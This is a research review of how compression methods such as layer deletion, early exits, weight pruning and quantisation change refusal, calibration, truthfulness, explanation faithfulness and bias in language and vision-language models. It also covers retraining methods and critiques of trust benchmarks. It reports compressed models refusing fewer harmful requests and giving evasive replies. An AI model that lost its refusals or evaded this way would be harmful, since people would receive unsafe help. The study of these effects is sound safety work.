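Here $f_a^{v}$ and $f_b^{t}$ are the image and text vectors for one captioned picture, $m$ and $n$ are the number of image and text vectors, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In LLaVA-1.5, the penalty reduced unsafe answers by up to 16.3% without any safety data. This result supports the idea that unfamiliar image vectors weaken refusal, but the experiment did not involve early exits.

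Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, kept LLaVA-1.5's language model whole but discarded 75% of the image vectors. Discarding vectors at random barely changed the average attack success rate (54.0% before and 52.7% after). Six methods that keep the vectors judged most important raised it to between 59.8% and 63.2%, with little loss of usefulness. Losing a large part of the picture therefore did not weaken safety in itself, and the effect depended on which part was lost.

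They explain this by how the language model divides its attention within the picture. If $S$ is the total weight of the harmful parts and $N$ that of the harmless background, the harmful parts receive a share of

$$\rho = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

With invented weights of 2 and 8, the share is 20%. If the method discards three quarters of the background, $N$ falls from 8 to 2 and the share rises to 50%. Restoring some of the background and shifting attention towards it reduced attack success by up to 62%. This explanation can't apply directly to the early exits, because Bachu and colleagues used pictures with no harmful parts, but both are cases where refusal weakens because the input has changed.

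*Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images* (2025) reports that models are also sensitive to where the image vectors sit in the prompt, even though moving them removes no content. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) gave three newer reasoning models written safety guidance and found that it worked less well when the harmful instructions appeared in a picture instead of in the text. For MiMo-VL-7B-RL, attack success rose from 2% to 21%.

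The best explanation is probably that early exits weaken refusal by changing the input the language model receives. To test this more directly, researchers could give one model the same harmful requests as text alone, with a blank picture passed through the full encoder, and with an ordinary picture passed through a shortened encoder. If missing image content weakens refusal, the blank picture should weaken it at least as much as the early exit does.

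The same mismatch could explain some of the refusal that ordinary language models lose when pruned, even when the deleted layers had no special role in refusing. It may be one reason Llama-3.2-1B lost so much of its refusal gap in Dhoka and colleagues' experiment even though it kept all its likely safety layers.

### Training the model to refuse at each exit

If the problem is a gap in training, then safety training with the unfamiliar features should help. Bachu and colleagues adapted proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and call their version L-PPO. It works as follows:

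1. Train a reward model on pairs of answers, so that it scores the answer people preferred above the other one.
2. Give the vision-language model a harmful request and a harmless picture, using the features from the chosen encoder layer.
3. Score the model's answer with the reward model, and subtract a penalty if the language model has drifted far from its original behaviour.
4. Compare the result with the score that a second model, the value model, expected. The difference is the advantage, $\hat{A}$.
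5. Make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in small steps.

The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(-K\hat{A},\; -\mathrm{clip}(K,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right], \qquad K = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid P(e_l), e_T)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid P(e_l), e_T)}$$

The ratio $K$ measures how much more likely the answer has become since the last round. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, making a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely in one round does not improve the objective any further. The only difference from ordinary PPO is that $e_l$ comes from the chosen exit instead of the usual layer. Training adjusts the language model with LoRA and keeps the encoder and projector frozen.

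LLaVA-1.5 was trained on RedTeam 2K and tested on the custom prompts. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, was used for comparison. The table shows the share of answers judged harmful.

| Exit layers | Llama Guard: before | Llama Guard: supervised | Llama Guard: L-PPO | Volunteers: before | Volunteers: L-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75% | 51% | 45% | 30% | 18% |
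| 9–16 | 70% | 69% | 48% | 55% | 20% |
| 17–24 | 49% | 45% | 21% | 66% | 13% |

L-PPO reduced harm in every group and did better than supervised fine-tuning, which hardly helped at the middle exits. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell from 8.4% to 6.5% at the earliest exits and changed by less than half a percentage point elsewhere, so L-PPO did not reduce harm by making the model refuse everything. The language model could therefore learn to refuse more often with the same features, which fits the explanation that its earlier training had not covered those features.

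However, Llama Guard still judged 38% of the trained model's answers harmful on average, and some of the improved answers were evasions. At layer 15, when asked for bomb-making instructions, the model apologised and wrote that it wasn't sure what the question was. When asked for a website about making guns, it wrote only that making a gun in the city was possible. These answers are harmless, but they don't show that the model recognised the requests as harmful.

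Bachu and colleagues argue that each update should improve the model's expected reward, but this guarantees safety only to the extent that the reward model scores safety correctly. Before training, the reward model gave its highest scores to the earliest exits, where Llama Guard found the most harm. They attribute the smaller improvement at these exits to incoherent answers, which the reward model had not learned to score.

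The results also give only limited evidence that the training generalises to new requests. The training and test requests may overlap, because RedTeam 2K draws partly on AdvBench, the source of the custom prompts.

A larger gap is that the results don't show whether training at one exit, such as layer 12, would also protect another, such as layer 18. L-PPO trains the model for one encoder layer at a time. Bachu and colleagues leave a version that covers all layers at once to future work, and worry that it could weaken the protection at individual layers or make the model less useful. One option would be to choose an exit at random for each training example, as Azizi and colleagues did with loops. Until someone tests this, a system that chooses a different exit for each picture would need safety training and testing at every exit it might use.

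## Honesty, truthfulness and confidence after pruning

Developers want an aligned model to answer honestly and signal when it may be wrong, as well as to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have measured several related properties in pruned models, though mostly after removing parts of layers or individual weights rather than whole layers.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A model is honest if it says what it believes, and truthful if what it says is true. A language model's "belief" usually means the answer that its internal state, or its replies to neutral questions, consistently favour. If a model reliably names Canberra as the capital of Australia but agrees with a user who insists it is Sydney, its answer is both dishonest and false. A model that had only ever learned "Sydney" would give the same false answer honestly.

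A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A well-calibrated model can still make many mistakes. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and faithfulness. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a pruned model's internal state still separates true statements from false ones, which could help to check the model's honesty. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) measured the truthfulness of written answers. None of the three papers measured honesty directly.

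### Removing only the attention part

Tropeano and colleagues worked with five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Qwen-3. They removed the attention parts of up to 16 of the 32 or 36 layers, one at a time, and kept every MLP part. A layer without attention computes only

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

The parts chosen for removal had the lowest Block Influence on eight passages of web text, and most were in later layers. Removing attention saves a lot of memory because each attention part stores vectors for all the earlier tokens.

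Models tolerate the loss of attention parts much better than the loss of MLP parts. In earlier experiments that Tropeano and colleagues cite, Mistral's MMLU accuracy stayed above 60% without 12 of its attention parts, but fell below 30% without four of its MLP parts. In another comparison, removing eight attention parts lowered Mistral's average score from 70.3% to 69.7%, while removing eight MLP parts lowered it to 53.4%. One plausible reason is that several attention parts bring in much the same information. Other research has found the MLP parts critical for reasoning.

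Removing attention might also weaken refusal less, since Zong and colleagues found that MLP weights transferred far more refusal between models than attention weights did. Tropeano and colleagues did not test refusal, as their eight tests cover science questions, reading comprehension, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another.

### Does calibration fail before accuracy?

They measured calibration by expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into ten equal ranges of confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each range:

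$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in range $b$ and $n$ is the total. An ECE of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every range.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 95% and it gets 48 right, or 80%. On the other 40, its average confidence is 65% and it gets 24 right, or 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. If pruning raises the two confidence levels to 99% and 69% without changing any answers, accuracy stays at 72% but the ECE rises to 0.15.

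Something similar happened in several experiments, though calibration improved in others. In the table, BoolQ is a yes-or-no reading test. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in SST-2, it judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive.

| Model and test | Attention parts removed | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, BoolQ | 8 | 77.7%, 76.5% | 0.029, 0.071 |
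| Llama-2 7B, RTE | 8 | 62.8%, 59.9% | 0.032, 0.131 |
| Llama-3 8B, BoolQ | 16 | 82.1%, 80.7% | 0.060, 0.121 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 8 | 83.6%, 83.0% | 0.074, 0.065 |
| Qwen-3 4B, SST-2 | 13 | 89.9%, 89.9% | 0.088, 0.023 |

The RTE result comes from only 277 questions. With that few, a perfectly calibrated model could easily have an ECE of around 0.05 by chance, but 0.131 is well above that. The Llama-3 result is less typical than it looks, because BoolQ was one of the few tests on which the model's accuracy held up with 16 attention parts removed. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, its accuracy fell from 81.5% to 56.4%.

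Tropeano and colleagues count 31 of 40 combinations of model and test in which pruning can worsen calibration, but that count includes cuts deep enough to damage accuracy too. A moderate cut helps show whether calibration fails before accuracy does. With eight attention parts removed, accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points in 22 of the 40 combinations. Among these 22, calibration error (ECE) rose in nine, fell in twelve and stayed the same in one. The three rises of more than 0.02 were all in Llama-2, and on one of those three tests, SST-2, the model was no better than guessing even before pruning.

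Calibration therefore doesn't consistently fail before accuracy. On ARC-Easy, the two mostly failed together. Llama-3's ECE was 0.076 both before pruning and with eight attention parts removed, when its accuracy was still 80.6%. ECE rose to 0.232 with 16 removed. But the exceptions are large enough that a developer who relies on a model's confidence, such as to decide which answers a person should check, would need to measure calibration again after pruning.

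A model's ECE can also fall because it makes more mistakes. Intact Mistral classified 85.8% of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews correctly, with an ECE of 0.226. It must have been mostly underconfident, because an overconfident model with these figures would need an average confidence above 100%. If it was underconfident in every confidence range, its average confidence was about 63%. Removing three attention parts lowered its accuracy to 73.5% and its ECE to 0.085, which on the same assumption gives an average confidence of 65%. In that case, its ECE fell mainly because its accuracy dropped closer to its confidence, which hardly changed.

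These figures also give little information about how a model expresses doubt in words. Tropeano and colleagues computed confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the available answers, without asking it how sure it was. A pruned model could assign sensible probabilities and still write every answer in the same assured tone.

### Explanations made by outside tools

The faithfulness tests used LIME and Kernel SHAP, two tools that estimate how much each word of the input contributed to an answer. Both hide different combinations of words, record how the model's confidence changes, and fit a simple formula that gives each word a weight. Because these explanations come from outside tools rather than from the model itself, the results don't show whether pruning makes a model misdescribe its own reasoning.

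If the tool has found the words that matter, deleting them should lower the model's confidence, while keeping only those words should leave it nearly unchanged. The two corresponding measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Here $m$ is the model's confidence in its original answer, $x$ the full input and $r$ the top-ranked words. For example, if confidence is 0.9 on the full text, 0.5 without the top words and 0.8 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.1. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency suggest a faithful explanation. Tropeano and colleagues averaged both measures over the top 10% to 50% of tokens, using 200 examples from each test.

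Llama-3 on BoolQ gives the most striking result:

| Attention parts removed | Accuracy | ECE | Comprehensiveness (LIME) | Sufficiency (LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.1% | 0.060 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 82.0% | 0.059 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 3 | 82.1% | 0.056 | 0.369 | 0.126 |

Removing one attention part barely affected accuracy or calibration, but it made LIME's explanations far less faithful. Removing two more brought both measures almost back to their original levels. Kernel SHAP showed the same reversal on a smaller scale. This pattern does not fit well with a gradual loss of transparency. The first removal may have changed how the model responds to texts with words deleted, which are unlike anything in normal use, without much changing how it processes complete texts.

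The two tools also sometimes disagree. Removing eight attention parts from Llama-2 lowered comprehensiveness on BoolQ from 0.282 to 0.112 with LIME, but only from 0.118 to 0.096 with Kernel SHAP. Lower confidence could explain some of the declines, because confidence that starts lower has less room to fall when words are removed from the input.

Four people also marked the words they considered relevant in a small sample of inputs. The overlap between their choices and the tools' top-ranked words stayed fairly stable under pruning. After pruning, an explanation can therefore look just as sensible to a reader while describing the model's behaviour less accurately.

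### Reading truth from the internal state

Fu and colleagues studied lie detectors, small classifiers that use a model's internal state to predict whether a statement is true. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short statements on six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, in positive and negated forms. They recorded the running vector at the last token of each statement and trained a classifier on these vectors.

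They removed no whole layers. Their pruning method, Wanda, sets individual weights to zero. It scores the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ as

$$A_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the input it multiplies. At 50% sparsity, half the weights in each layer become zero, starting with the lowest scores. Lie detectors trained on the pruned model were less accurate on every set of statements than those trained on the intact one.

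Because of this damage, Fu and colleagues tested whether some layers should lose fewer weights than others. They measured each layer's separability, the variance between the groups of true and false statements divided by the variance within them. Layers 10 to 15 separated the statements best at every level of pruning, with a peak at layer 12. The researchers then pruned the layers with high separability more lightly and the others more heavily. The detectors performed worse than they did after equal pruning, apparently because the early layers lost too many important weights.

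Their final method, Truthful Pruning aligned by Layer-wise Outliers (TPLO), corrects this in three steps:

1. Set each layer's sparsity according to its separability, within fixed limits.
2. In the first ten layers, replace these values with those from OWL, an existing method that protects layers with many outliers. An outlier here is a weight whose score is more than five times the layer's average.
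3. Shift all the values by the same amount, so that the average is 50% again.

In an invented model with four layers, separability gives sparsities of 56%, 52%, 44% and 48%. If OWL assigns 50% to each of the first two layers, the average falls to 48%, so the last step adds 2 points to every layer. The final values are 52%, 52%, 46% and 50%.

Hallucination detection was 88% accurate after TPLO removed half of the model's weights. Fu and colleagues also report better scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result is weaker evidence, because some of the text they used to score the weights came from an expanded version of that test.

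The classifier shows only that the model's internal state carries information about whether a statement is true, not that the model is more truthful or honest. The statements came from existing public data sets, and the model's own answers might not match that information. Azizi and colleagues found a similar gap in recurrent-depth models, where a probe could still detect harmful requests after the model had largely stopped refusing them.

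The method would also miss the damage from most depth pruning, because the vector at layer 12 depends only on the layers up to that point. If a developer deleted layers 21 to 28, the vector for each statement and the detector's classification of it would not change, even if the shortened model answered every question wrongly. To learn anything about such a model's honesty, an experimenter would have to compare the detector's classifications with what the model writes.

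### Truthful by saying little

In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested models from the Llama-2 generation on written answers to TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, many of which invite a popular false answer. Separate classifiers judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. Like Fu and colleagues, Xu's team pruned weights rather than removing layers.

The oddest result comes from Llama-2-7B, a base model without chat training. The researchers used magnitude pruning, which simply removes the smallest weights. When they increased the share removed from 50% to 60%, truthful answers rose from 35.7% to 61.1%, while informative answers fell from 90.3% to 41.5%. Xu and colleagues also report the share of answers that were both, so it is possible to work out the other combinations:

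| Llama-2-7B's answers | Intact | 50% of weights removed | 60% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 30% | 28% | 16% |
| True but uninformative | 7% | 8% | 45% |
| False but informative | 63% | 62% | 26% |
| False and uninformative | 0% | 2% | 13% |

Uninformative answers accounted for the whole increase in truthful answers. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false. Many of the answers here may not have been proper sentences, since the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 16 to 1,916 between the two levels of pruning. A damaged model can therefore be scored as truthful, and broken text can be mistaken for safe behaviour in the same way.

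Requiring answers to be both true and informative usually solves this problem, but not always. Tülu-2-13B, a version of Llama-2 trained to follow instructions, scored 56.8% on the combined measure when intact, 52.8% with half its weights removed and 66.7% with 60% removed. Removing more weights is unlikely to have made the model more truthful, and with three other pruning methods it scored between 29% and 35% when 60% were removed. The classifiers may have misjudged the answers that scored 66.7%, and someone would need to read them to find out.

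The less extreme cuts are more useful for comparing truthfulness with ability. With half its weights pruned by a method called GBLM, Tülu-2-13B scored 44.4% on TruthfulQA's combined measure and 51.3% on MMLU. An 8-bit version, which is close to the original model, scored 55.6% and 56.7%. Relative to the 8-bit version, the pruned model kept 80% of the TruthfulQA score and, after correction for guessing, 83% of the MMLU score, so truthfulness and knowledge declined by almost the same proportion.

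Chat training made these models more truthful, and pruning removed part of that gain. Intact Tülu-2-7B scored 19.5 points higher than the base model Llama-2-7B on the combined measure. After pruning removed half the weights from both, the gap was 9 to 12 points, depending on the pruning method. In the 13B models, the gap shrank from 24.5 points to between 16 and 20. The base models also became less truthful, so general damage explains some of the decline, but the chat models lost more.

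Training after pruning did not fully restore truthfulness. Xu and colleagues pruned half the weights of Llama-2-7B and then gave it the full instruction training, with 326,000 examples. Depending on the pruning method, the resulting models scored 5.0 to 5.3 out of 10 on the conversation test MT-Bench, compared with 5.9 for an unpruned model with the same training. Their combined TruthfulQA scores were 36% to 42%, compared with 58%, so they recovered more of their conversational ability than their truthfulness. Dhoka and colleagues found that refusal came back easily when the healing data included refusals. Truthfulness may be harder to restore partly because a true answer often requires a particular fact, while a refusal can follow a stock pattern.

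### Deception, sycophancy and admitting ignorance

None of these three studies tests whether a model that has lost whole layers deceives its users, tells them what they want to hear (sycophancy) or admits that it doesn't know something. Their results can't settle these questions indirectly either, because a well-calibrated model could still give in to an insistent user, and a model whose internal state separates true statements from false ones could still assert a false one.

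A test of sycophancy would have to separate dishonesty from lost knowledge. One way is to ask each model a set of factual questions neutrally, then repeat the ones it answered correctly with the user confidently suggesting a wrong answer. Suppose an intact model answers 100 questions correctly and keeps 90 of those answers under pressure, while a pruned model answers 60 correctly and keeps 36. Most of the fall from 90 to 36 reflects lost knowledge, so it is better to compare the share of correct answers each model kept, which is 90% for the intact model and 60% for the pruned one.

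A test of whether a pruned model admits ignorance needs to include questions that the model can answer, just as a test of refusal needs harmless prompts. If an experimenter asked only about invented people and counted how often the model said that it didn't recognise them, a model that says "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score.

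## Trustworthiness benchmarks for compressed models

Several research groups have tested compressed models on many measures of trustworthiness, from privacy to stereotyping. But compression can mean at least five methods. A developer can set individual weights to zero, narrow the layers by removing some of their units, delete whole layers, store each weight in fewer bits (quantisation), or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation).

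*LLMCBench* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison. Of three later studies, *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) covers the widest range of methods, *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares compressed models with models that were small from the start, and *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) measures stereotyped answers.

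| Study | Weights deleted | Layers narrowed | Layers deleted | Quantised | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| von Rad and colleagues | Yes | Yes | One model | Yes | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | One model |
| Rath and Maliakkal | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The three 2026 studies tested 88 compressed models for trustworthiness between them, and only one of these had lost whole layers.

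### An early index without refusal

Yang and colleagues tested four quantisation methods and three kinds of sparse model. Wanda and SparseGPT set individual weights to zero, while LLM-Pruner removes whole channels, which makes the layers narrower. The trust index combines retention on AdvGLUE, which alters the text of language tasks to mislead the model, with retention on TruthfulQA.

$$T = 100\sqrt{\frac{R_{\text{robust}}^2 + R_{\text{truthful}}^2}{2}}$$

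Each $R$ is the retention on one of the two tests. All the quantised models scored above 95, and all the sparse models scored below 95. Among the sparse methods, LLM-Pruner had the highest score, 94.09, but the lowest index for general performance, 68.61. Yang and colleagues conclude that better performance does not guarantee better trustworthiness.

Guessing could explain part of LLM-Pruner's result. After pruning, Llama-3-8B scored 29.9% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, so little of its knowledge was left. The index does not correct for guessing, which can be misleading. For example, one of the benchmark's performance tests is QNLI, a yes-or-no test of whether a sentence answers a question. Intact Llama-3-8B scored 50.9% on it and the pruned version 50.6%, so the pruned model kept 99% of the intact model's score even though both did about as well as guessing. AdvGLUE includes an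 altered version of the same task.

The formula also favours uneven results. Yang and colleagues chose a quadratic mean to limit the influence of outliers, but it gives more weight to the higher score. A model with 120% retention on one test and 60% on the other gets an index of 95, compared with 90 for an ordinary average. Xu and colleagues found that a damaged model can also become more "truthful" on TruthfulQA by saying less. Neither test involves harmful requests, so a model could stop refusing them entirely and still score 100.

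### The one model that lost layers

Von Rad and colleagues tested compressed versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 30 trust datasets. They used the six dimensions of TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. All scores measure retention relative to the intact model, so 100 means no change.

NVIDIA made the depth-pruned model, *Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth-Base*, by deleting half of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, then training the rest by distillation on 94 billion tokens. (The model card lists 32 layers, but the model's 4.5 billion parameters are consistent with 16.) Its counterpart, *Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Width-Base*, keeps all 32 layers but makes them narrower, with a hidden size of 3,072 instead of 4,096. The two models have the same parent and similar sizes, so comparing them shows what deleting layers does beyond the effects of compression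 in general.

| Measure | Intact | Minitron-Depth | Minitron-Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.4% | 60.9% | 58.0% |
| GSM8K | 76.8% | 29.9% | 51.6% |
| Harmful requests refused | 87% | 36% | 36% |
| Truthfulness index | 100 | 71 | 54 |
| Safety index | 100 | 86 | 84 |
| Fairness index | 100 | 69 | 75 |
| Robustness index | 100 | 84 | 79 |
| Privacy index | 100 | 62 | 70 |
| Ethics index | 100 | 82 | 86 |

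Deleting layers damaged maths ability far more than narrowing them did, but the two resulting models refused harmful requests equally often, and each did better on three of the trust indices. Whether Minitron-Depth lost more of its refusals than its ability again depends on the ability test. It kept 41% of its parent's refusals and 39% of the GSM8K score, but nearly all of the MMLU score.

However, both Minitrons are base models, without the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. NVIDIA's model card mentions only a small portion of "alignment style data" in the distillation set. Von Rad and colleagues say they used instruction-tuned models unless otherwise stated, so the intact model had presumably learned to refuse. Most of the fall from 87% to 36% could therefore reflect safety training that the Minitrons never had. For the same reason, their equal refusal rates are weak evidence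 about whether trained refusal survives the removal of layers.

Von Rad and colleagues suggest that Minitron-Depth reasons poorly because it has fewer layers, regardless of which ones NVIDIA removed. To support this, they pruned weights in only the first or second half of LLaMA-3.1-8B, and reasoning fell to about 10% of its original level in both cases. But this experiment removed no layers, so it can't show the effect of reduced depth. The drop is also hard to reconcile with their main results, where the model kept 40 to 48% of its reasoning even though they zeroed half of all the weights, compared with less than 10% in this experiment.

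### How a safety index hides lost refusals

The safety index averages retention on three tests: resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of plain harmful requests, and a score on harmless XSTest prompts that sound dangerous. A higher XSTest score counts as better, so it is apparently the share of these prompts that the model answers. For Minitron-Depth, the calculation is

$$\frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{87.90}{86.97} + \frac{66.50}{57.00} + \frac{35.95}{86.97}\right) = 86.4$$

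The terms are, in order, jailbreaks, XSTest and harmful requests. The model lost more than half of its refusals, but the index makes it look 86% as safe as its parent, partly because it answered more of the harmless prompts, which offsets the lost refusals. If the XSTest score has this meaning, a model that answered every request would score 0 on jailbreaks and harmful requests and 1.75 on XSTest, giving it a safety index of 58.

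The same thing happens with LLaMA models whose weights were pruned with Wanda. The 2:4 pattern sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, which lets some graphics cards run the model faster.

| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Harmful requests refused | XSTest score | Jailbreaks resisted | Safety index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87% | 57% | 87% | 100 |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 78% | 62% | 91% | 100.7 |
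| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 60% | 65% | 91% | 95.7 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 89% | 62% | 37% | 84.4 |
| Minitron-Depth | 36% | 67% | 88% | 86.4 |

With half its weights removed, the model refused fewer harmful requests than the original but scored as slightly safer. Subtracting the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on harmful ones gives a refusal gap, which is only rough because the two sets of prompts come from different collections. The gap is 44 points for the intact model, about 25 for the 2:4 model, 2 for Minitron-Depth and −1 for Minitron-Width. The Minitrons refused harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate, as expected of models with little safety training.

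Von Rad and colleagues' main conclusion is that retained performance does not predict safety. Across 17 compressed models, the rank correlation between average performance and the safety index was −0.04, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. But models that kept more of their performance generally also kept more of their tendency to refuse harmful requests, with a rank correlation of about 0.83, or about 0.67 without the six quantised models, which lost little of either. The lack of correlation with the index comes from its other two parts.

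The jailbreak results may also contain errors. Thirteen of the 19 jailbreak scores match, to two decimal places, a score in the column for harmful requests, usually one for a different model, and three compressed versions of Qwen all scored exactly 35.00%. Some numbers may therefore be in the wrong place. The automated judge was also unreliable on this test, agreeing with a human on only 8 of 13 jailbreak answers, compared with 13 of 13 answers to plain harmful requests. It labelled one refusal harmful because the model had replaced letters with digits.

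Some of the ability scores raise similar doubts. Most of the knowledge scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B match those Yang and colleagues published for the older Llama-3-8B. For two quantisation methods, GPTQ and AWQ, the two papers give identical scores on all six tests, although Yang and colleagues used 8-bit versions and von Rad and colleagues list 4-bit ones. The near-perfect knowledge retention of the 4-bit models therefore needs confirmation.

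### Compress a larger model or train a small one?

Lin and colleagues used four of TrustLLM's dimensions (ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness) and left out safety and truthfulness. They excluded structured pruning, the category that includes deleting layers, because without retraining it often damages a model badly. Their overall score is the plain average of the four dimensions, and they report no separate tests of ability.

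They recommend quantising a larger model rather than training a small one from scratch. The table shows some of the models this advice is based on, with sizes estimated from parameter count and bits per weight.

| Model | Approximate size | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.7 GB | 51% | 49% | 60% | 47% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 GB | 66% | 28% | 62% | 49% | 51.2% |
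| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4-bit | 0.75 GB | 79% | 40% | 67% | 69% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 GB | 78% | 41% | 69% | 72% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 3.5 GB | 84% | 40% | 68% | 29% | 55.3% |

At about 1 GB, the quantised model clearly won overall, though SmolLM2 did better on privacy. At about 3 GB, the uncompressed 1.5B model scored almost 10 points higher than the quantised 7B model, because the 7B model did so badly on fairness. The 7B model was ahead on ethics but slightly behind on privacy and robustness, and its average over those three dimensions was a little higher. The advice therefore holds for the smallest models but depends on the fairness score for larger ones. The winning "larger" model is also small by Lin and colleagues' definition, which puts small models below 1 to 2 billion parameters.

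Distillation gave a modest improvement. Training Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the 7B model raised its overall score from 54.9% to 56.5%. The experiment did not include a comparison with ordinary training on the same data, so some of the gain may have come from the data rather than the teacher.

Weight pruning did more harm than quantisation in most of the comparisons, but the overall score sometimes hides the damage. Llama-3.1-8B pruned by Wanda in the 2:4 pattern is the clearest case:

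| Llama-3.1-8B | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 81% | 49% | 72% | 36% | 59.5% |
| Pruned | 60% | 42% | 47% | 72% | 55.3% |

Ethics and robustness scores each fell by more than 20 points, but the overall score fell by only 4 because the fairness score doubled. This pruning probably did not make the model fairer. Von Rad and colleagues saw similar gains on one fairness test in models with 2:4 pruning, and attribute them to poorer instruction following. The test is designed to force the model to state a preference between social groups, and a model that no longer follows instructions well is less likely to state one.

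This average does not include refusal, so a fall in refusal can't lower it. Adding refusal as a fifth dimension would help only a little. If a hypothetical model scored 60% on each of the other four dimensions and its refusal rate fell from 90% to 45%, the average would fall by only 9 points, from 66% to 57%, even though the model refused half as many requests as before.

### Stereotyped answers after weight pruning

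Rath and Maliakkal tested one behaviour in much more detail. They gave three chat models 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. The text given with each of these questions does not contain enough information to answer it, so the right response is to choose "unknown", much as the right response to a harmful request is to decline. They pruned the models with Wanda and two simpler methods, and asked every question five times.

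| Model | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, half the weights removed | Stereotyped answers, intact | Half removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.9 | 13.1 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4 | 4.5 | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.4 | 5.7 | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

The results in the table are for Wanda. Removing half of Mistral's weights raised its perplexity on ordinary text by only 3.5%, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the 84% rise in its stereotyped answers. Random guessing would produce a stereotyped answer a third of the time, so the pruned model's rate of 52% means that it favoured stereotypes.

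Rath and Maliakkal report that pruning with Wanda preserves fluency but increases bias the most, which they call the Smart Pruning Paradox. At 50% pruning, however, this pattern appeared in only one of the three models, Mistral. Gemma and Phi lost more fluency than Mistral but did not become more biased. At 70%, all three gave many more stereotyped answers, but Gemma's rate was the same as guessing and its perplexity had risen more than sevenfold, which looks more like general damage than a selective loss of caution.

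With 70% of the weights removed, the models gave at least one stereotyped answer on 48 to 59% of the questions on which the intact model had given none in five attempts. Some of these changes would occur by chance even without pruning, because five attempts can miss an occasional stereotyped answer. But after 10% pruning the share was at most about 1%, so chance explains little of the increase.

This kind of pruning did not shrink the model files, because a zero takes up as much space as any other weight, and the models ran no faster on the Apple hardware used in the study. Rath and Maliakkal recommend quantisation or structured pruning to reduce size and increase speed, but they did not test how either affects bias.

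### Safety reporting for released models

NVIDIA's model card for Minitron-Depth has scores for knowledge, common sense, maths, summarising and code, but none for refusal. NVIDIA warns there that the model may give toxic responses, especially to toxic prompts. The lack of a refusal test matters less because Minitron-Depth is a base model, and anyone who builds a chat assistant from it would normally add safety training.

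Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 is a more important case, because NVIDIA pruned it after alignment. NVIDIA (2025) describes training and aligning a 62-layer model with 12 billion parameters, then compressing it to 9 billion. Jetson AI Lab's *Nemotron Nano 9B v2* lists 56 layers for the smaller version. This design counts attention and feed-forward parts as separate layers, so losing six is roughly equivalent to losing three ordinary transformer layers. Six layers hold at most about 1.3 billion parameters, so NVIDIA must have narrowed the remaining layers too.

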